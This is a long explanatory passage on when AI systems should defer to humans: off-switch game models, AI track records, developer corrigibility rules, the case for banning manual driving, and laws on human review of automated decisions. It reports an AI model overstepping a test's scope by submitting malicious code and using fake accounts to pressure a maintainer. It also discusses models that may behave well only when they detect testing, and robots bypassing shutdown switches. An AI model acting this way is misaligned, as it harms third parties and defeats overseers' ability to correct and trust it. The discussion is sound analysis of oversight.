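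The human comes out ahead if the designers hard-code the off switch so that the robot stops on command, whatever it has calculated. She can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. If the robot can bypass the switch, she loses again.

A shutdown order matters most when a machine's goals are wrong, and in those cases the proof that the machine will obey no longer applies. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether a robot's readiness to disobey is desirable, as Milli and colleagues think, or a flaw, as Carey does. The flight robot helps by choosing a better flight than the one the traveller ordered, while the robot in Carey's example causes a disaster because it won't stop. A designer can permit the first kind of disobedience and rule out the second, so the two views conflict less than they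 seem to. Milli and colleagues also recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve.

### When the machine knows more

The original off-switch game assumes the human knows everything the robot knows. A machine that judges better than people often does so because it has information they lack. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that such a machine can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

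In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | +3 | −5 (a crash) |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

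If the assistant always asks permission, the human decides with only her half of the information. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore includes some actions she cannot veto.

But if the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can decide every case correctly, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the machine can pass on everything it has observed, a rational human can safely make every decision. A machine that knows better should therefore explain itself before it disobeys. However, a short message may not include everything that matters, and in some versions of the game limited communication makes the best machine defer less. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues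 also showed that real people struggle to use what a machine tells them.

### How could anyone show that the machine is better?

When a machine refuses an order based on information a human doesn't have, she can't tell whether the refusal is wise or the result of a bug, so she has to rely on the machine's record. Utah has begun to build such a record in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

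If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, Utah can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 100. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 in 100. A rarer error, affecting 1 patient in 1,000, has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. If reviewers count every disagreement with a physician as an error, the pilot can show that the AI matches physicians but not that it is better. The main protection for patients is that the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, which makes anything like the −1,000 outcome unlikely.

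A record of this kind measures competence at a task. The robots in the formal models also have trustworthy goals, because the researchers define them as aiming only at what is good for the human, but developers of real systems can't guarantee this by definition. A system can be excellent at reaching a goal and still use means that the people who set the goal would never accept.

In July 2026 this happened during cybersecurity tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to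 a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a problem that is harder to fix than the flight robot's missing feature, though it looks similar because the model pursued its assigned goal and overlooked limits that its testers took for granted. When they replayed the test in simulation, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The model had the relevant fact available and attacked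 anyway, so a fuller picture of human goals might not have helped. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Newer models did better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they knew they were being tested. Anyone who wants to give a machine more freedom based on its test results needs to know which, because a machine that behaves well only when it detects a test would still pass.

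METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, met the same difficulty when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that depart from what their developers intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If people trust a model mainly because it can't do much damage, that reason weakens as models improve and may not apply at all to a machine that judges better than people do.

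METR also had much less information than Utah's physicians, who see every prescription for the first 500 patients. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR states that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions did not change.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write rules that put human control first even when a model might do better without it. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under this code, Mythos 5 should have reported that it couldn't retrieve the data. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in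 training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. It gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development, and explains why. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist being corrected or shut down. Anthropic restated the policy in November 2026 during a public dispute among AI leaders, which Axios covered in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*.

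One of Anthropic's reasons for wanting Claude not to resist oversight is that training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values or false beliefs without being aware of it. Another is that Anthropic wants a model that people can trust on the evidence they have. Claude might be right that resisting its overseers would do good in a particular case, and they might agree if they knew what it knew, but they don't. Anthropic accepts in the constitution that this will sometimes mean losing something valuable. In Garber and colleagues' file example, the loss comes from always asking, which earns the assistant 1 when it could have earned 1.75.

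The off-switch figures suggest when waiting for a human is worth the loss. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting loses 0.6 per decision when the bad outcome is −10 and gains about 35 when it is −1,000. If the machine can't distinguish the two kinds of decision, always waiting is better than always acting as long as more than about 1 decision in 60 is dangerous. If people could verify that the machine identifies the dangerous decisions, they could let it handle the rest alone.

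These figures leave out the time and attention it takes to ask a human in a busy hospital. A rule against resisting shutdown takes much less of both, because nobody has to do anything until someone wants to stop the machine. A hospital could let its AI refuse to issue a drug the patient is allergic to, much as the guide dog refuses to step into the road, and still require it to hand over the case when a doctor tells it to.

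None of this guarantees that a model will follow the rule. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in objectives is enough to make a machine accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. But today's language models learn their rules through training, which provides no such proof.

At high levels of autonomy, Mirsky's argument conflicts with the developers' rules. Mirsky suggests that a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, while Microsoft's draft would have it stay inside. If the robot is right about the fire, people could die because it stayed. But a robot that leaves whenever it calculates that there is an emergency will also leave when it is wrong, which is what the fence is meant to prevent. Designers can give the robot permission in advance for emergencies they foresee,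 for instance by having the fire alarm open the gate. In emergencies that nobody foresaw, following the rule means losing whatever the robot would have saved by leaving.

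## Does one person's refusal make the system worse for others?

A person who refuses an AI can harm others. In the earlier calculation of random opt-outs, the extra errors affected only the people who had opted out. That is roughly right for a patient who chooses a doctor's diagnosis over a more reliable machine's. But if she drives herself to the hospital among automated cars that crash less often than people do, her mistake may injure a cyclist.

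Refusals can also burden a shared institution, because each one takes up a human reviewer's time. Suppose a benefits office has one reviewer who can handle 10 cases a week on average, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queue model, the average time from request to decision is 1 / (10 − requests per week), in weeks. That is half a week with 8 requests a week and two weeks with 9.5. About a fifth more requests therefore quadruple the average wait, including for people whose cases the system got badly wrong. Refusals also give developers fewer cases to learn from, and if the people who refuse have unusual conditions, the system may stay bad at handling those conditions.

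*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) separates an algorithm's harms to people who had some say in using it from its harms to people who had none. The same distinction applies to refusals, but the type of decision doesn't always determine whether a refusal puts others at risk. A patient who declines an AI's reading of her wrist X-ray puts only herself at risk. If the X-ray is of her chest and the doctor misses tuberculosis, her family could catch it.

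### Should human driving become illegal?

Refusing to let AI drive is the standard example of a refusal that endangers others. Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that people who favour handing some decisions to AI often argue that once automated cars are statistically safer, it is logical for humans to drive far less, if at all.

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, go further and argue that human driving should become illegal. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, they write, but a much weaker right to put others at risk without consent. Every driver puts others at risk, and the public tolerates this because people need to get around. It is much less tolerant of unnecessary risks, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. Once automated cars can make the same journeys at less risk to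 others, the extra risk from a human driver is also unnecessary, and the driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". For the same reason, Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law toward restricting manual driving. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver for taking the wheel of a car that would have driven itself more safely, or sue the manufacturer for giving it a steering wheel. They doubt that any government could ban all manual driving at once, because owners keep their cars for about a decade. They think it more likely that new cars will have to be fully automatic, or that the law will forbid people to drive a car manually on public roads if it can drive itself.

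People who refuse automation and keep driving may also make the automated cars around them less safe for those who use them. Automated cars can share information and predict one another's movements, but human drivers are harder to predict and may learn to cut in front of a car that always brakes.

### How much safer are robotaxis?

The argument for a ban requires automated cars to be safer for other people, and there is now good evidence that one company's cars are. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers do not, so the researchers read each crash report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

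Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles with no human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

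A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, and were not significantly worse in any crash type. In Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Injuries to people outside the car matter most for Sparrow and Howard's argument. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 65.

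The comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. The human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a lower rate for Waymo doesn't prove that it is safer than a careful driver in a new car.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that nobody was aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, which explained about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone. But empty seats can't explain why fewer pedestrians were injured, or why Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, because airbags also fire in empty cars. Jang cites an older study in which automated vehicles had about five times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk, but that study mixed driverless cars with cars that only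 assist a driver.

Jang also offers some support for the idea that human drivers are part of the remaining problem. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into them. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars might explain some of this, though Jang found no sign of it.

This evidence does not show that other companies' cars are equally safe. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's own claim. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would average about 1.5 crashes over that distance and have about a one in five chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore too short to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

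### Objections from liberty and access

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Crashes harm others, so the principle seems to favour a ban on manual driving. Opponents of a ban reply that the harm must violate someone's rights, and that one person's driving is too small a risk to do so. We let people drive for pleasure, although they could stay at home and endanger nobody. Someone who drives the same distance to work instead of taking an automated car adds less risk, because the automated car would also have imposed some, so if we accept the pleasure drive, we should accept the commute too.

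The risk from one driver is small. On Waymo's figures, human drivers are in about 0.2 more crashes that kill or seriously hurt someone per million miles than its cars are. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would add about one such crash every 500 years, but a million such people would add about 2,000 a year. These figures include crashes that hurt only the driver and crashes that someone else caused, so the harm one driver does to others is smaller. The comparison with pleasure drives shows that the law now tolerates a risk of this size from each person, but the law need not ignore the total. Michael Dorf, in a column for Justia (2016), points out that nobody now objects to a ban on selling cars without turn signals, even though drivers could use hand signals instead.

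Müller and Gogoll (2020) defend a ban on manual driving in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* They argue that the risk from traffic is not negligible and that people accept such risks only in return for something. Today most people who bear the risk also drive, or depend on others who do. If most of them stopped driving, they would still bear the risk from the remaining drivers but get much less in return, so the case for tolerating it would weaken.

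Access is a stronger objection, at least for now. A ban on human driving would do little harm to someone who can afford a new car or a robotaxi, but it could leave the owner of a fifteen-year-old car with no way to get to work. Sparrow and Howard (2020), in *Make way for the wealthy?*, add that once people pay for each trip, companies can sell different levels of road access at different prices. Automated cars would also give many people who can't drive, such as some older and disabled people, freedom they now lack. That is a good reason to make the cars widely available, but not to ban human driving before they are.

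### When the right people refuse, and when the wrong ones do

So far the comparison has used averages, but the people who refuse a system may differ from everyone else. Suppose again that a diagnostic system errs in 4 cases in 100 and humans err in 10. This time, the system errs in 15 cases in 100 for a tenth of patients, perhaps those with a rare condition, and in about 2.8 for the rest. Humans err in 10 for both groups. The effect of a tenth of patients opting out depends on which tenth it is:

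| Who opts out | System's errors per 100 of these patients | Total errors per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 4 |
| Exactly the tenth it serves badly | 15 | 3.5 |
| A random tenth | 4 | 4.6 |
| A tenth made up only of other patients | 2.8 | 4.7 |

The change in total errors is still the share of people who refuse multiplied by the gap between the human and system error rates, but the system's rate must now be its rate for the people who refuse. If the system would have done worse than a human for those people, their refusals reduce errors, even if the system does better on average.

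To choose well, a patient would need to know how often the system errs for people like her, how often the doctor does, and whether she belongs to the group the system serves badly. The last is the hardest to know. In this example, refusals reduce total errors only if at least 59% of those who refuse come from the badly served tenth. A symptom or suspicion that leads people to refuse would therefore have to be at least 13 times as common in that group as outside it. Suppose 90% of the group refuse, but so do 20% of everyone else, because many people believe they are unusual. Total errors then rise from 4 to about 4.9 in 100, even though nearly everyone who should have refused did.

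Few patients could find these error rates for themselves. Dowding and Taylor argue that people need institutions that let them evaluate algorithms and choose among them, because users can't inspect a complex system directly. For example, a hospital could publish error rates for different conditions. But if the hospital can tell from its records which patients the algorithm serves badly, it should send them to a doctor without waiting for them to ask. An opt-out is most useful when the patient knows something that isn't in her records.

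The most dangerous drivers may be the most likely to refuse automated cars. Sparrow and Howard note that a small share of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so an automated car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 have 2 crashes per million miles and the other 10 have 22, for an average of 4, close to the rate IIHS found. If everyone used a car as safe as Waymo's, the rate would be 1.28. It would rise to about 1.35 if 10 of the careful drivers kept driving themselves, but to about 3.35 if the 10 reckless ones did, an increase nearly 30 times as large.

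Some people also refuse for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A patient usually wants the correct diagnosis, but a defendant at a bail hearing wants to be released. If defendants could choose between a judge and an algorithm, the dangerous ones would choose whichever was more likely to release them by mistake, and more people would be harmed as a result.

### Refusals as evidence

Refusals can also benefit people who accept the system, because they give researchers something to compare it with. If a hospital's system decides every case, the hospital may still learn from later tests how often it was wrong, but not whether its doctors would now do better. In other settings, even the errors are hard to see. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, the study of bail judges by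 Angelova and colleagues needed similar defendants whom other judges had released.

The comparison group doesn't have to be large. Waymo calculates that its crash comparison would be almost as precise with 100 million miles of human driving as with billions. In the medical example, if doctors diagnosed 500 patients a year and got 50 wrong, the hospital could be 95% confident that the doctors' true error rate was between about 7.5% and 13%. While the system is better, having doctors diagnose these patients would cause about 30 extra errors a year. If the system's error rate later rose unnoticed to 15% among 100,000 patients, it would make about 5,000 more errors a year than doctors would.

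People who choose a human decision are an imperfect comparison group, however. Suppose the patients who opt out are exactly the tenth whom the system serves badly. The hospital would see its doctors err in 10 cases in 100 and the system in only 2.8, and might abolish the opt-out because the doctors seemed so much worse. But the doctors did better than the system would have on the same patients, where it would have erred in 15 cases in 100. The hospital could discover this by running the system on those cases too, with the patients' consent and without letting its answers affect their care. This would also give the developers the data they need to lower the system's error rate. A hospital with too few refusals could instead assign a small random share of consenting patients to a doctor.

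### Vaccination and the right to refuse treatment

Compulsory vaccination is the usual precedent for overriding a personal choice to protect others. A person who refuses a vaccine, like one who insists on driving, can expose others to a risk they haven't accepted. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in 2016 that even libertarians should accept compulsory vaccination, and Müller and Gogoll adapt one of their thought experiments from him.

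The harm from refusing vaccination builds up differently from the harm from refusing automated driving, though. If each person with a disease would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, outbreaks die out once more than about 93% of people are immune. Another refusal does little harm above that level, but below it the disease can spread. Each additional human driver, by contrast, adds some risk however many others there are. For some benefits of automated traffic, the last few refusals do the most harm. Sparrow and Howard expect that cities could remove traffic lights once no human drivers remain, so a handful of people who keep driving could prevent this for everyone. A driving ban is easier to justify than compulsory vaccination in one respect, because it puts nothing into anyone's body.

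A patient who declines an AI diagnosis is closer to one who refuses treatment. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse an operation even if she will die without it, so a doctor's greater chance of error is a weak reason to forbid her to choose a doctor's diagnosis. Even this right has limits when others are at risk, as when health authorities isolate a person with infectious tuberculosis who won't take the medicine. The right to refuse treatment also covers only declining the AI. If she wants a doctor instead, she is asking the hospital to provide a service, which a patient who refuses an operation is not, and she needs a further argument to show that the hospital owes her one.

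### When could harm to others justify removing an opt-out?

Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five things engineers consider when they ask whether a risk is acceptable: informed consent, voluntary acceptance, the balance of benefits and harms, safer alternatives, and a fair distribution of both risks and advantages. On the road, consent counts against the driver as well as for her, since she accepts the risk but the cyclist doesn't. Taken together with the problem of who refuses, these considerations suggest that harm to others justifies removing an opt-out only if:

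- the people who actually refuse put others at substantial extra risk, in the conditions where they would refuse;
- milder measures would leave much of that risk in place;
- those who lose the choice can reach and afford the alternative, and it doesn't serve them much worse;
- someone keeps checking that the system is better, and the opt-out returns if it no longer is.

A general ban on human driving would fail this test today. Waymo's lead is large, but Waymo is one company operating on some streets in a few cities, and most people can't yet use its cars. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet, partly because other companies don't have to publish their mileage. Removing the opt-out from AI diagnosis would usually fail the first condition, because the extra risk falls on the patient who refuses.

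Milder measures could reduce the harm from human driving. A state could require dangerous drivers to use automated cars and let careful ones keep driving. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* defends a right to drive but limits it to non-public roads, because of the harm drivers do to others. That would preserve driving as a hobby, but it wouldn't satisfy the Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that wants states to protect Americans' right to drive where and when they like.

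Governments could also charge people who refuse for the costs they impose on others. On the IIHS figures, a human driver has about 2.8 more crashes per million miles than a Waymo car. If each extra crash cost other people $20,000 on average, the charge would be about 5.6 cents a mile, or $560 a year for someone who drives 10,000 miles. Insurers may do much of this without a new law, since Sparrow and Howard expect them to offer cheaper policies to people who give up driving. There is a precedent in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccine.

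A flat charge for refusing deters poor people more than rich people, so a fair charge would have to depend on income. It should also exempt people for whom the system does worse than a human, because their refusals reduce errors. A charge is harder to defend at a benefits office, since many applicants couldn't pay it. The office could instead hire a second reviewer, or let people who give a specific reason to think the system is wrong go to the front of the queue.

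## What do present laws let people refuse?

Few laws now let people opt out of a machine's decision, so there is seldom an opt-out for a government to remove or charge for. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three forms of the right: contesting a decision before a human reviewer, opting out, and excluding machines from a kind of decision. An exclusion protects people whether or not they ask for it. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed some form of the right to a human decision.

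Many of these endorsements are only guidelines. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), for example, said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", and to reach someone who can quickly fix a problem. It was not binding, and even if it had been, "where appropriate" would have left room to argue against an opt-out when the human does worse than the system.

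### Article 22 and decisions by machine alone

The best-known binding rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Denying someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically rejecting an online loan application counts as similarly significant.

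Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right to object or a general prohibition, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the question as open. A company could automate freely under a right to object until somebody objected, whereas under a prohibition it needs a legal ground before it starts. The EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, so that is the better reading today.

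It therefore belongs mainly to the third form, but it excludes very little, because a machine may still advise the human who makes the decision. The idea goes back at least to 1978. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a French law of that year that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for a decision that assessed someone's behaviour.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If neither of the first two exceptions applies, a person can in effect opt out by withholding consent. Under the contract exception, she can't refuse beforehand. Under both the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Where a law authorises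 the decision, that law must set out its own safeguards.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without protection, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having a clerk pass on a score that determines the outcome.

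People can use these powers only if they know about them. A Dutch survey published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. People also need to know what to challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that without this information the right to contest can become meaningless. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim to a regulator or court and can't simply refuse to answer.

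### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking the prohibition in Article 22. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts after persistently low ratings. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. The original complaint, from more than 170 drivers, went to the French regulator, CNIL. CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention".

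Uber disputes this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, states that Uber has appealed and that no court has given a final judgment.

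PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the GDPR allows a company to score and deactivate drivers, and that the case against Uber rested on the lack of a human. The authority therefore didn't need to show that the software was bad at detecting fraud. Even if Uber had proved that its software made half as many mistakes as its staff, it would still have needed one of the GDPR's three exceptions. Its policy of letting drivers dispute a suspension would not have been enough either, because the right to contest a decision is required in addition to an exception.

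### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. In PPC Land's view, the Uber case would have looked different under that text. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

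National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. A presidency note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but makes the contract exception easier to use. Under current law, a lender that could easily have a person decide struggles to argue that automation is "necessary". Under the draft mandate of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the lender would not be barred from automating the decision just because a human could also make it. The applicant would keep her right to contest a refusal.

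The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. A draft report by two of Parliament's committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The present Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

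The United Kingdom has already moved further. Rijo notes that since 5 February 2026, UK law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records. For most of these decisions, a right to contest has replaced the earlier prohibition.

### An override for the operator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, usually nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

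None of this lets the person affected by a decision refuse anything. A job applicant might benefit if a recruiter overrides a bad score, but Article 14 doesn't give her the right to make the recruiter look again.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force in July postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body.

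The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a safer system may need less. But high accuracy doesn't remove the duty to make an override possible, and the Act doesn't require anyone to show that overrides improve decisions.

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California comes closest to a general opt-out. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace a human decision-maker. The business must tell people before it uses the technology on them and, in principle, let them opt out.

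The business need not offer the opt-out if it offers a human appeal. It must then explain how to appeal and appoint a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, considers what the person submits, and has the power to change the decision. The business chooses which to offer, so a Californian who wants a human from the start may have to accept an automated decision first.

The exception may preserve much of a better system's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 700 of them should get one. The system makes 40 errors, wrongly refusing 20 people and wrongly accepting 20. If everyone opted out and human lenders decided 10% of cases wrongly, there would be 100 errors. If instead all 300 people refused by the system appealed to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the system was right, she would reverse 18 of the 20 wrongful refusals but also grant 28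 loans that the system had rightly refused. There would then be 50 errors, only 2 of them wrongful refusals.

The appeal adds errors in this example, but all of them favour the applicants. The lender loses money on the bad loans, so it has a reason to appoint a reviewer who rarely reverses decisions. Reviewers who defer to the system would also help fewer than 18 people. An appeal comes after the harm has begun, which matters to someone who has lost her income. Its value to the person who makes it depends on more than its effect on the error rate.

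Two other exceptions depend on how well the system works. A business may deny an opt-out from a system that it uses only to assess people's ability for hiring or admission, or only to allocate work and set pay, provided that the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. None of these laws comes closer to making accuracy a reason to deny people an opt-out. But the system doesn't have to work better than a human, so a hiring system that predicts performance fairly well could qualify even if the recruiters it replaced had predicted it better.

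### Corroboration and reconsideration

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, doesn't let workers choose whether a human or a machine makes decisions about them. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, work samples or witness interviews. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading.

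This human check can only block a punishment the system recommends, so it works like an override in the cautious direction. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 40 are unjustified. If reviewers fail to corroborate 30 of those 40, and also 96 of the 960 justified ones, total errors rise from 40 to 106. The check is still worthwhile if dismissing someone unjustly is more than 3.2 times as bad as keeping someone who should go, which most people would probably accept.

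Enforcement of SB 947 is weak. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, and workers can't sue. They receive written notice only after the employer has acted, because SB 947 dropped the advance notice required by an earlier bill that Newsom had vetoed. A companion law, AB 1883, prohibits one use of AI regardless of how accurate it is. From 1 January 2027, employers can't use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, with an exemption for safety.

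Colorado's approach is closer to a right to contest decisions. Its 2024 AI law provided for an appeal against harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible, except when an appeal was not in the person's interest, for example because delay would endanger their life. The state has since passed the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and its Department of Law issued an interim draft of the rules on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on that draft, discusses disclosure, data correction and reconsideration of decisions in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.

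Thornhill proposes that companies give reasons specific enough to challenge. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to check. If she learns that it counted four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve, she can check whether it missed any. Thornhill also asks for reviewers who can change the outcome and for records of what they considered. These are proposals, so how much Colorado's right to reconsideration helps people in practice depends on the final rules.

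### Does it matter if the system is better?

| Law | What it provides | Effect of a system that beats its human alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Exclusion of decisions by machine alone; contest under the contract and consent exceptions | None; accuracy is not an exception |
| UK law since 2026 | Contest, for most decisions | None; the system may decide alone in either case |
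| AI Act, Article 14 | Operator's override | Oversight may be lighter, but an override must remain possible |
| California privacy rules | Opt-out, or an appeal in its place | No opt-out from some hiring, admission, work and pay systems that merely "work" |
| California SB 947 | Compulsory corroboration | None |
| Colorado | Reconsideration | Depends on the final rules |

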